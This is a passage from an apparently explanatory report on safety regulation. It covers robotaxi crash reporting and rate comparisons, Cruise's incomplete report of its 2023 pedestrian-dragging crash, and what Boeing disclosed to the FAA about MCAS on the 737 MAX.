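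NHTSA can read the redacted text and ask for more. In March 2026 it requested data on eight reported incidents, and Tesla, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the answer private. The redactions mainly affect researchers, journalists and customers, who can see that someone died in a crash but not what the car did.

### Turning reports into a rate

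A crash rate is the number of crashes with a given outcome divided by the miles driven. To calculate one for a robotaxi company, a researcher selects the crashes in which the automated system was on, keeps the latest version of each report, removes duplicates, and then chooses an outcome to count, such as an airbag deployment. The researcher has to get the mileage from a source other than the crash reports, usually the company.

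The researcher then needs the human drivers' rate for the same outcome, on similar roads, counted in the same way. The counting is easy to get wrong. Suppose human drivers cover 10 million miles and have 20 crashes, each between two cars. That is 2 crashes per million miles but 4 crashed cars per million miles. A robotaxi company reports every crash involving one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the 4. Using the 2 would make the robotaxis look twice as bad relative to human drivers.

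Tesla's safety statistics show how much these choices matter. Company leaders have called a car using FSD ten times safer than one driven by a person. According to the senators' letter, which relies on a Reuters investigation, Tesla made three choices that favor its cars. It counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed and compared them with national figures for crashes in which a car was towed, a much broader category. It compared its fairly new cars with a national fleet that is much older on average. It counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been on in the 5 seconds before it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.

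A critic can also choose among benchmarks. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), a trade blog article, compares Tesla's robotaxis with three human crash rates. The robotaxis' crash rate is about 3.5 times a human rate of one collision per 200,000 miles, four times Tesla's own figure of one per 229,000, and nearly nine times a rate of one per 500,000. The benchmarks differ mainly in how many minor collisions they include, and a robotaxi operator has to report many minor collisions that human drivers never report.

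### Waymo against human drivers

The most careful comparisons with human drivers concern Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by the company's own researchers. It takes Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and covers all the miles the company's cars had driven with nobody in the driver's seat up to January 2025. The human benchmarks come from crash records for the same areas and kinds of road.

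Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The biggest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer such collisions with an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). The researchers divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse, but a real difference in the rarer types could easily have gone undetected.

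Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so a benchmark from police records is too low. Kusano and colleagues corrected for this with a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the human rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%, which favors Waymo. Without the correction, the 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections would still be about 94%. The correction would matter much more if Waymo's crash rate were close to the human rate.

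The mileage is Waymo's own figure. If the company had claimed twice as many miles as its cars really drove, the true reduction would be 92% instead of 96%. The reduction would disappear only if Waymo had inflated its mileage 25-fold, which is hardly believable, especially now that it also has to report its miles to the California DMV. Mileage errors matter more in finer comparisons, such as between cities, where a modest error in assigning miles could reverse a small difference.

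Insurance claims provide a partly independent check. An injured person has a financial reason to file a claim whether or not the police came, and insurers keep their own records on human drivers. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues from the reinsurer Swiss Re and from Waymo examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles.

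| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

The second percentage is uncertain because it rests on only two injury claims. Treating the claims as independent random events gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 99%, so even the low end clearly favors Waymo. The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data and some of the researchers. Liability claims are also slightly different from crashes, since they cover damage for which the car's operator may have to pay.

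### What critics say

Critics often object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. The senators made the point about old cars in Tesla's case. For Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues partly answered the objection by using only recent car models as the benchmark, and the reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because the records seldom show who was paying attention.

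Critics have a stronger case on deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would prove little. Fewer serious injuries are a good sign, but Waymo's cars could in principle have rare failures that are unusually lethal.

Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as Waymo's cars entering freeway construction zones. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. When a car passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing, Waymo's record counts those miles as crash-free.

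The senators want NHTSA to collect reports of such incidents. In response to similar requests, the agency said that reporting near misses would add to the burden on companies and that it also learns of problems from consumer complaints and the media. It is now planning tests of how automated cars behave in particular situations. But it has also dropped a proposed program that would have offered companies possible exemptions from federal safety standards in exchange for reporting and publicly disclosing information, according to Crowell's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

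### October 2, 2023

All these calculations assume that each report describes its crash properly. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, then fled. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet.

Engineers later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to pull the car out of traffic after a side impact, so the car drove toward the side of the road with the woman underneath. Most drivers would have struggled to avoid the first impact, but the second movement resulted from a software error that could have recurred in any Cruise car running the same version. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November.

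Cruise staff met several regulators on October 3, including NHTSA and the DMV, and played a video of the crash. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. The DMV learned from another government agency what was missing and received the complete video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

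Cruise also had to file a written report with NHTSA, which still required one within a day. The report described the collision but not the dragging. A reader would have learned that a robotaxi had hit a pedestrian whom another car had already struck, and would probably have concluded that the robotaxi's collision was bad luck.

### The inquiry and the penalties

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its January 2024 report to the boards of Cruise and General Motors, the firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. It said that staff had planned to play the video without commentary, and that internet problems had probably interrupted the playback. It blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators, but it did not find that employees had intended to deceive them in those meetings.

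An inquiry commissioned by the company under scrutiny deserves some suspicion, but this one was harshly critical of Cruise and revealed far more than outsiders could have found. Its finding on intent looks weaker now, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine. The finding and the admission are compatible, since the first was mainly about the meetings and the second was about the written report, but anyone who relied on the inquiry alone would have judged the company too favorably.

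NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for Cruise's incomplete crash reporting. The agency also required Cruise to report its fleet size and miles driven for at least two years. It doesn't ask companies in general for this exposure data. California's utilities regulator collected another $112,500.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It never got back its permission to run cars without a driver in California, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service. As with Volkswagen's certificates, the regulator's greatest power was its control over whether the company could operate.

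### Who holds the recording

Rescuers could see that the woman was under the car, but only Cruise had video of how she got there. Its legal duty to report the crash did not make up for regulators' lack of the video. The penalties gave Cruise a reason to be truthful only to the extent that it expected to be caught, and regulators could catch an omission only by getting the video.

The current reporting form would not prevent a similar omission. It has a field for what the car was doing before the crash, but a second movement after the impact would normally appear only in the narrative, which the company writes and can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public. The agency argues that companies usually get in touch about serious crashes, but Cruise did get in touch and the omission still happened.

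When commenters asked for independent verification in 2026, NHTSA answered that verification would delay the reports and that it already checks them against police reports, news coverage and complaints. Those checks work well for finding a crash that a company failed to report at all, but they are much less reliable for finding an event that only the car's cameras recorded. NHTSA could avoid the delay by keeping the present deadline for the written report and requiring the complete, unedited video and vehicle data a few days later, at least when someone has died or gone to the hospital. California's new rules allow the DMV to request video after a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance, but an officer must first have seen a violation.

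## The 737 MAX before the crashes: what the FAA was told

NHTSA received Cruise's account only after a crash, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, examines an airliner's design before it carries passengers. The FAA can also ask the manufacturer for more information during the review. It spent nearly five years reviewing Boeing's 737 MAX before certifying the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA engineers responsible for certification had not known how powerful Boeing had made that software.

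### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and decided to update the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, and the previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one required test maneuver, a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column's resistance decrease as they pulled back, but FAA rules required a smooth response. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says Boeing first considered small metal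 vanes on the wings. When these proved unsatisfactory, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilot. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight. If the pilots brought the nose back up and the sensor was still wrong, MCAS could activate again. It activated more than 20 times on the flight that ended in the first crash.

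Pilots normally raise the nose with the elevator, a movable surface at the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevator.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Because the MAX was an update, the FAA amended the 737's existing type certificate (its approval of the design) instead of issuing a new one. The review therefore covered only the parts that Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. It left out the angle-of-attack sensors, which were unchanged and not affected by MCAS. The rules did not require a review of unchanged parts that affected a changed one, as the sensors affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, recommended closing this gap.

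The FAA also delegated much of the work to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives, who checked that designs met the agency's requirements. Boeing's organization for delegated work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45. Only 24 of those 45 were engineers, and they also had to cover Boeing's other airliners.

At first the FAA let Boeing's organization approve about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and it handed over more as the project went on. The agency initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

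In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives were supposed to try to resolve problems within Boeing's organization before involving the FAA's experts.

### Ten seconds instead of four

A possible failure's hazard class determines how closely engineers have to examine it. The main classes are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and a worse class requires a lower probability of failure and stronger safeguards. The class can depend on what pilots can see. In notes from a 2014 meeting, Boeing rated an MCAS failure as minor if the aircraft warned the crew and major if it didn't.

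Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move a little over 1 degree in that time, which Boeing expected pilots to cope with.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. At the same rate, the stabilizer would move more than twice as far in 10 seconds as Boeing assumed. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that a second employee had reacted faster in the simulator. When a colleague asked whether trained pilots would be quick enough, that employee said the question needed more analysis.

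The test pilot's slow response was a good reason to run more tests, though one result doesn't show how long pilots usually take. Test pilots often know which fault is coming, so an airline pilot who doesn't know could take even longer. Boeing recorded the response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said it had no record of sharing the documents and had not been required to share them.

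The FAA could have questioned the four-second figure without seeing Boeing's test. The figure came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognize a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it. A 2013 NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

The reviewers also questioned one of Boeing's probability calculations. Boeing had to show that the probability of an MCAS failure it classed as hazardous was no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. According to the reviewers, the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for showing that a system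 was reliable enough.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speeds. In March 2016, two program leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at those speeds.

Within hours of deciding to redesign MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had told the agency that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to remove MCAS from the manual.

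The removal affected the FAA as well as pilots. The FAA board that set training requirements was not fully aware of MCAS, so it couldn't properly judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the redesign, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. Its report draws on a timeline of the certification compiled by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020).

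Boeing also did not repeat its safety analysis when the software requirements changed. The last analysis covered Revision C, which had values only for high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case. It had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would correct each before the next.

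Some Boeing employees had doubts about MCAS. An authorized representative asked in 2015 whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot during a test flight, and a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data but did not pass them on to the FAA. An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is close to what later happened in both crashes.

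Even the chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to it. If an FAA official had asked him the right questions, he might therefore have given wrong answers in good faith.

### Why Boeing played MCAS down

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. With Southwest's 200 firm orders and 191 options, the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

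In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. The description was technically correct, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system, but it gave FAA staff little reason to suspect that MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

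### The alert that most of the aircraft lacked

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. This alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft because the software had linked it to a display sold as an option.

Boeing tested the alert software in July 2015 and missed the problem, then found it in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, and an authorized representative consented. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. A manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018, two months before that airline's crash, described the alert as if it worked.

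The alert would not have switched MCAS off, and the FAA's acting head later said that safety regulations had not required the alert. But the design the FAA had approved included it, so aircraft without it did not match their certificate.

### What reached the FAA

Boeing withheld some of this information and disclosed other parts in pieces that nobody put together. The table shows what the FAA had before the first crash and how it might have learned the rest.

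| Information | What the FAA had | How it could have learned more |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot needed over 10 seconds | Nothing, as far as investigators could find | Ask for the tests behind the hazard class |
| The sensor alert did not work on most aircraft | Nothing | Test an aircraft without the optional display |
| MCAS existed | Repeated mentions by name | Already known |
| MCAS had become more powerful at low speeds | Known to flight-test staff, not certification engineers | Require a new safety analysis after each redesign |
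| MCAS relied on one sensor | Not clear from the certification documents | Ask for a single, full description of MCAS |
| Boeing's assumptions about pilots | A summary of the hazard analysis | Ask for the internal documents behind it |

The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one, according to the inspector general's finding quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. FAA staff instead concentrated on areas they considered high-risk, such as the larger engines and the landing gear (The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*). With so few engineers, they had to set priorities, but they based them on Boeing's description.

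The documents also made MCAS hard to understand. Many were revisions of papers for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The summary of the hazard analysis arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a formal review, since it used the stabilizer in a new way, and that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This suggests that a complete description of MCAS was the missing information most likely to have changed the outcome. The 10-second result would also have been powerful evidence, but Boeing could have dismissed it as the result of one slow pilot. MCAS's reliance on one sensor would have been much harder to explain away because it was a fact about the design.

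A better simulator test might also have revealed the danger. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can set off other warnings while also triggering MCAS, and those warnings can distract pilots from the stabilizer's movement. Boeing had not properly assessed the crew's workload when these happened together. The FAA could have asked for such a test without seeing any code, but only if it knew that the sensor controlled MCAS.

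### Where the inquiries disagree

All three official inquiries concluded that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS, but they differ on how much Boeing was to blame. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment", but it also accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators and instead tried to downplay it. A Boeing lawyer told the committee in September 2020 that employees had disclosed MCAS by name many times over the years and had called it "new".

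Both accounts can be true, because an FAA employee could know that MCAS existed without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that Boeing had made it more powerful. The inspector general's 2020 timeline supports the criticism of Boeing on this point. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes, including the large increase in how far MCAS could lower the nose.

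The inquiries also disagree about whether Boeing and the FAA followed the rules. In its second report, in 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG found that they had followed the established process, and it blamed weak guidance and poor communication for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Two senior House Republicans had drawn a similar conclusion from the 2020 timeline, arguing in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process but that its assumptions needed to be reexamined. The House committee's Democrats replied, in effect, that the system was broken if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

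The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure that the aircraft complied. It agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for updated aircraft, but asked the FAA to recheck the MAX against three rules covering the autopilot, the flight manual and stall tests.

The House committee said the FAA delegated too much to Boeing, while the joint review said that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. The joint review seems more convincing, because taking work back from Boeing would have helped only if the FAA had enough experienced engineers to do it. The inspector general separately said that Boeing's arrangements did not make its representatives independent enough.

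The investigators also had different levels of access. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records and heard from whistleblowers. The joint review's members had two weeks with the certification documents and could not see what Boeing or others had told FAA staff in briefings about MCAS. The Senate Commerce Committee later concluded that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review. It also found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was reconsidering the MAX.

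Boeing said it was committed to being open with the FAA, and the FAA said it was making significant changes to how it supervised delegated work, according to Reuters reporter Shepardson. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Boeing also acknowledged mistakes and pointed to a new safety committee on its board and a new requirement that engineers report to the chief engineer (Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures*).

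### The disclosure law of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also report failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem they need software to correct. Manuals must describe these systems to pilots. The FAA can fine a manufacturer up to $1 million for each knowing violation.

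MCAS would clearly fall under this law, whatever Boeing called it, because the duty to disclose depends on what a system does. The law might not have covered the 10-second test, because Boeing had classed the failure as major and could have argued that it did not expect a catastrophic result. Boeing would have had to disclose the failure mode, but perhaps not the evidence that its classification was wrong.

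In 2023 the FAA proposed guidance to help manufacturers identify what information they must submit to the agency. Outsiders can't easily judge how well manufacturers comply, because the submissions aren't sent to the public.

In June 2026, more than five years after its second report, the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One would update the rules for adding new technology to old aircraft models. The other would require the FAA group that evaluates pilot training to keep better records, including formal documentation of its approvals. Both concern weaknesses that had kept FAA staff from understanding MCAS.

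### How the criminal case ended

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that it had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department deferred prosecution under a 2021 agreement and later concluded that Boeing had breached it, but in May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Under the new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including about $444.5 million for a victims' fund, according to Hoodline's *Boeing Crash Families Shot Down as Appeals Court Slams Door on Case* (2026).

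The rest was for fines and for internal safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reports that the agreement also lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, at the department's request, so Boeing never stood trial. Thirty-one families of the victims asked an appeals court to revive the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled on March 31 that prosecutors had not violated the families' legal rights.

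The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained that the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and now said it came too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing will avoid prosecution as long as it keeps to the 2025 agreement.

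## The 737 MAX between the crashes: what one accident revealed

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Until then, most of what the FAA knew about MCAS had come from Boeing's descriptions. The crash gave investigators evidence independent of Boeing, and within about a week that evidence pointed to a false angle-of-attack reading. The 737 MAX kept flying for another four and a half months, until three days after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA had learned fairly quickly what went wrong on the Lion Air flight, but it badly overestimated the chance that another crew would cope.

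### The flight recorder and the evening before

Indonesia's transportation safety committee, KNKT, investigated the crash under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) cites as part of the legal basis. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Its investigators control the wreckage and flight recorders and don't need the airline's or manufacturer's consent to examine them. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built can send representatives, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer. Boeing could therefore take part, but unlike Cruise with its video, it could not decide what investigators saw.

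The flight data recorder stores the aircraft's movements, control positions and warnings. It also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before. Engineers in Denpasar had just replaced an angle-of-attack sensor, and nobody noticed that the replacement was miscalibrated. According to Aviation Safety Network, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off during takeoff. The copilot flew because the captain's display was unreliable. After the stabilizer had pushed the nose down three times by itself, the crew switched off power to its motor and continued to Jakarta.

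That flight showed that pilots could survive the fault with a procedure they already knew. The next crew faced the same fault and kept the aircraft under control for about 10 minutes before they crashed and died. Roger Cox, a retired US accident investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why only the first crew had coped.

Part of the answer is that the first crew did not log the continuous stick shaker or their use of the switches, according to the final report as recorded in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the airspeed and altitude equipment and cleared the aircraft to fly. The flight recorder had captured a near-disaster, but neither the engineers nor the next crew knew about it.

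KNKT published its preliminary findings on November 28 and said the earlier crew should have cut their flight short. It also found at least six malfunctions on flights since October 26, though Lion Air's president denied that the aircraft had been unfit to fly (The Jakarta Post, 2018). Boeing pointed to the airline's maintenance. A KNKT investigator said it was too early to tell whether the anti-stall system had contributed to the crash, according to BusinessLIVE's *Doomed Lion Air jet was not airworthy on penultimate flight, says report* (2018).

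### What pilots learned about MCAS

Most MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after the crash. The dates below come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| Date in 2018 | Who informed pilots | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 6 | Boeing, in a bulletin | A false sensor reading can make the stabilizer push the nose down repeatedly |
| November 7 | The FAA, in an emergency directive | The same danger, with orders to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer |
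| November 10 | Boeing, in a message to airlines | MCAS exists, and how it activates |
| November 12 and 13 | Newspapers | Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS |
| November 27 | Boeing, meeting American Airlines' pilots' union | Boeing was working on changes, perhaps ready in about six weeks |

The FAA mentioned MCAS in its draft directive but deleted the reference. Its head, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the name could have confused pilots in an emergency because it did not appear in their manuals. This is a weak defense, since the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals.

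The directive contained the procedure that had saved the earlier Lion Air flight, but it was weak at helping pilots recognize when to use it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but it might start again five seconds after they let go. The directive also listed many possible warnings without explaining what connected them, and it required no training.

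At the November meeting, a Boeing official called MCAS "a little bit of software" and said that Boeing had certified the system with the pilot as part of it. The pilots complained that nobody had told them they had this role. Boeing had not changed its position by January 2019, when it proposed that pilots need only read material about the revised MCAS. On March 1 the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that it might not be enough.

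### The December estimate

On December 3, 2018, FAA staff estimated how many fatal crashes the fault would cause over the fleet's life if Boeing never fixed MCAS. They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the agency relies on to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it. They assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a one-in-100 chance that a crew would fail to respond properly to the fault. The result was 15.4 fatal crashes.

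In simplified form, the calculation is

expected crashes = number of times the fault occurs × share of crews who fail to respond

If 1% of crews that encounter the fault crash, the fault must occur about 1,540 times to cause 15.4 crashes. The FAA's form, printed in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, gives 2,920.9 expected deaths, or about 190 per crash. The total includes five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

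FAA guidance called for action if the expected number of crashes was above 0.02. The estimate was 770 times as high. With the same number of faults, the fleet would have met the guideline only if at most about one crew in 77,000 failed to respond.

The one-in-100 figure was a judgment. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had chosen the same figure for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got hugely varying answers, and settled on one in 100 as reasonable. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative."

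The next table shows how much depends on this assumption. The last column roughly estimates the risk while the FAA waited for Boeing's fix, which it expected by July 2019. The estimate assumes a 30-year fleet life, an average of 400 aircraft in service for seven months, and a steady rate of faults.

| Crews who fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before the fix |
|---|---|---|
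| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% |

Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives a fleet life of about 45 years, which would lower the last two chances to 15% and 56%. Either way, the aircraft was unsafe in the long run under every assumption in the table. The FAA had to decide whether the aircraft could keep flying for a few months, and the assumption about crews mattered for that decision.

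Two crews were known to have met the fault, and one had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed to handle it, the chance of at least one crash in two encounters would be about 2%, so there was already some evidence that the failure rate was higher. That evidence is weaker than it looks because investigators learned of both flights only after the crash. Other crews might have met the same fault and coped without anyone noticing.

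Pilots' voluntary reports were one way to look for such crews. US pilots can confidentially report safety problems, including incidents that caused no damage, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. These reports can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt, but they can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar problems went unreported. A pilot who encountered the fault before November 2018 also probably wouldn't have known that MCAS was responsible. After a congressional hearing in December 2019, the FAA arranged for its head to receive regular updates on pilots' complaints.

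### Why the fleet kept flying

Dickson testified that the FAA had believed the emergency directive was sufficient as a temporary measure until Boeing changed the software, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). How far this justifies the decision depends on whether the estimate of 15.4 crashes already accounted for the directive. Marco News describes the figure as the result if nobody made any improvements after the Lion Air crash, but the House committee says it applied even with the directive in place. If the committee is right, the FAA could not count on the directive to lower the estimate.

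An FAA representative also argued that such analyses often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. That may be true for many defects, but here the most doubtful input probably made the analysis understate it.

Dickson told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In written answers, he acknowledged that the agency knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. KNKT took a year to finish its investigation, but the FAA did not need the full findings to see that the software was dangerous.

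Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387 and increasing the number of flights on which a sensor could fail.

### Who could have challenged the estimate

A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the estimate on December 11, 2018. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, later said he was not familiar with its details. The FAA refused to tell the House committee who else had known about it.

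In February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials briefed the two lawmakers who led the House's aviation oversight. The officials called the Lion Air crash a "one-off", even though the FAA's own estimate implied a fatal crash every two or three years.

Pilots' unions, airlines and foreign regulators had the expertise to question the one-in-100 assumption, but the FAA had not published that assumption. Boeing knew about its test pilot's 10-second response, but the FAA apparently did not. Anyone who had seen both the assumption and the test result would have had good reason to ask for a less optimistic figure, or at least for tests with ordinary airline pilots.

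The Wall Street Journal reported some aspects of the estimate in July 2019 (ProgramBusiness, *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*). The House committee released the document itself on December 11, 2019 (FlightGlobal), exactly a year after the board met and nine months after the aircraft was grounded.

Congress later ordered an outside review of the method, published as the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). FAA managers declined to discuss the MAX estimate even with this panel. The panel found that the agency had only one recognized expert in the method. It recommended independent peer review, at least after serious incidents, and research to measure how crews actually perform. Peer review would have been especially useful in December 2018, because reviewers could have tested the assumption without the FAA making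 the whole analysis public.

### Three days in March

The day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. By March 12, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no basis for grounding the plane, and that no other country's aviation authority had provided data to justify it.

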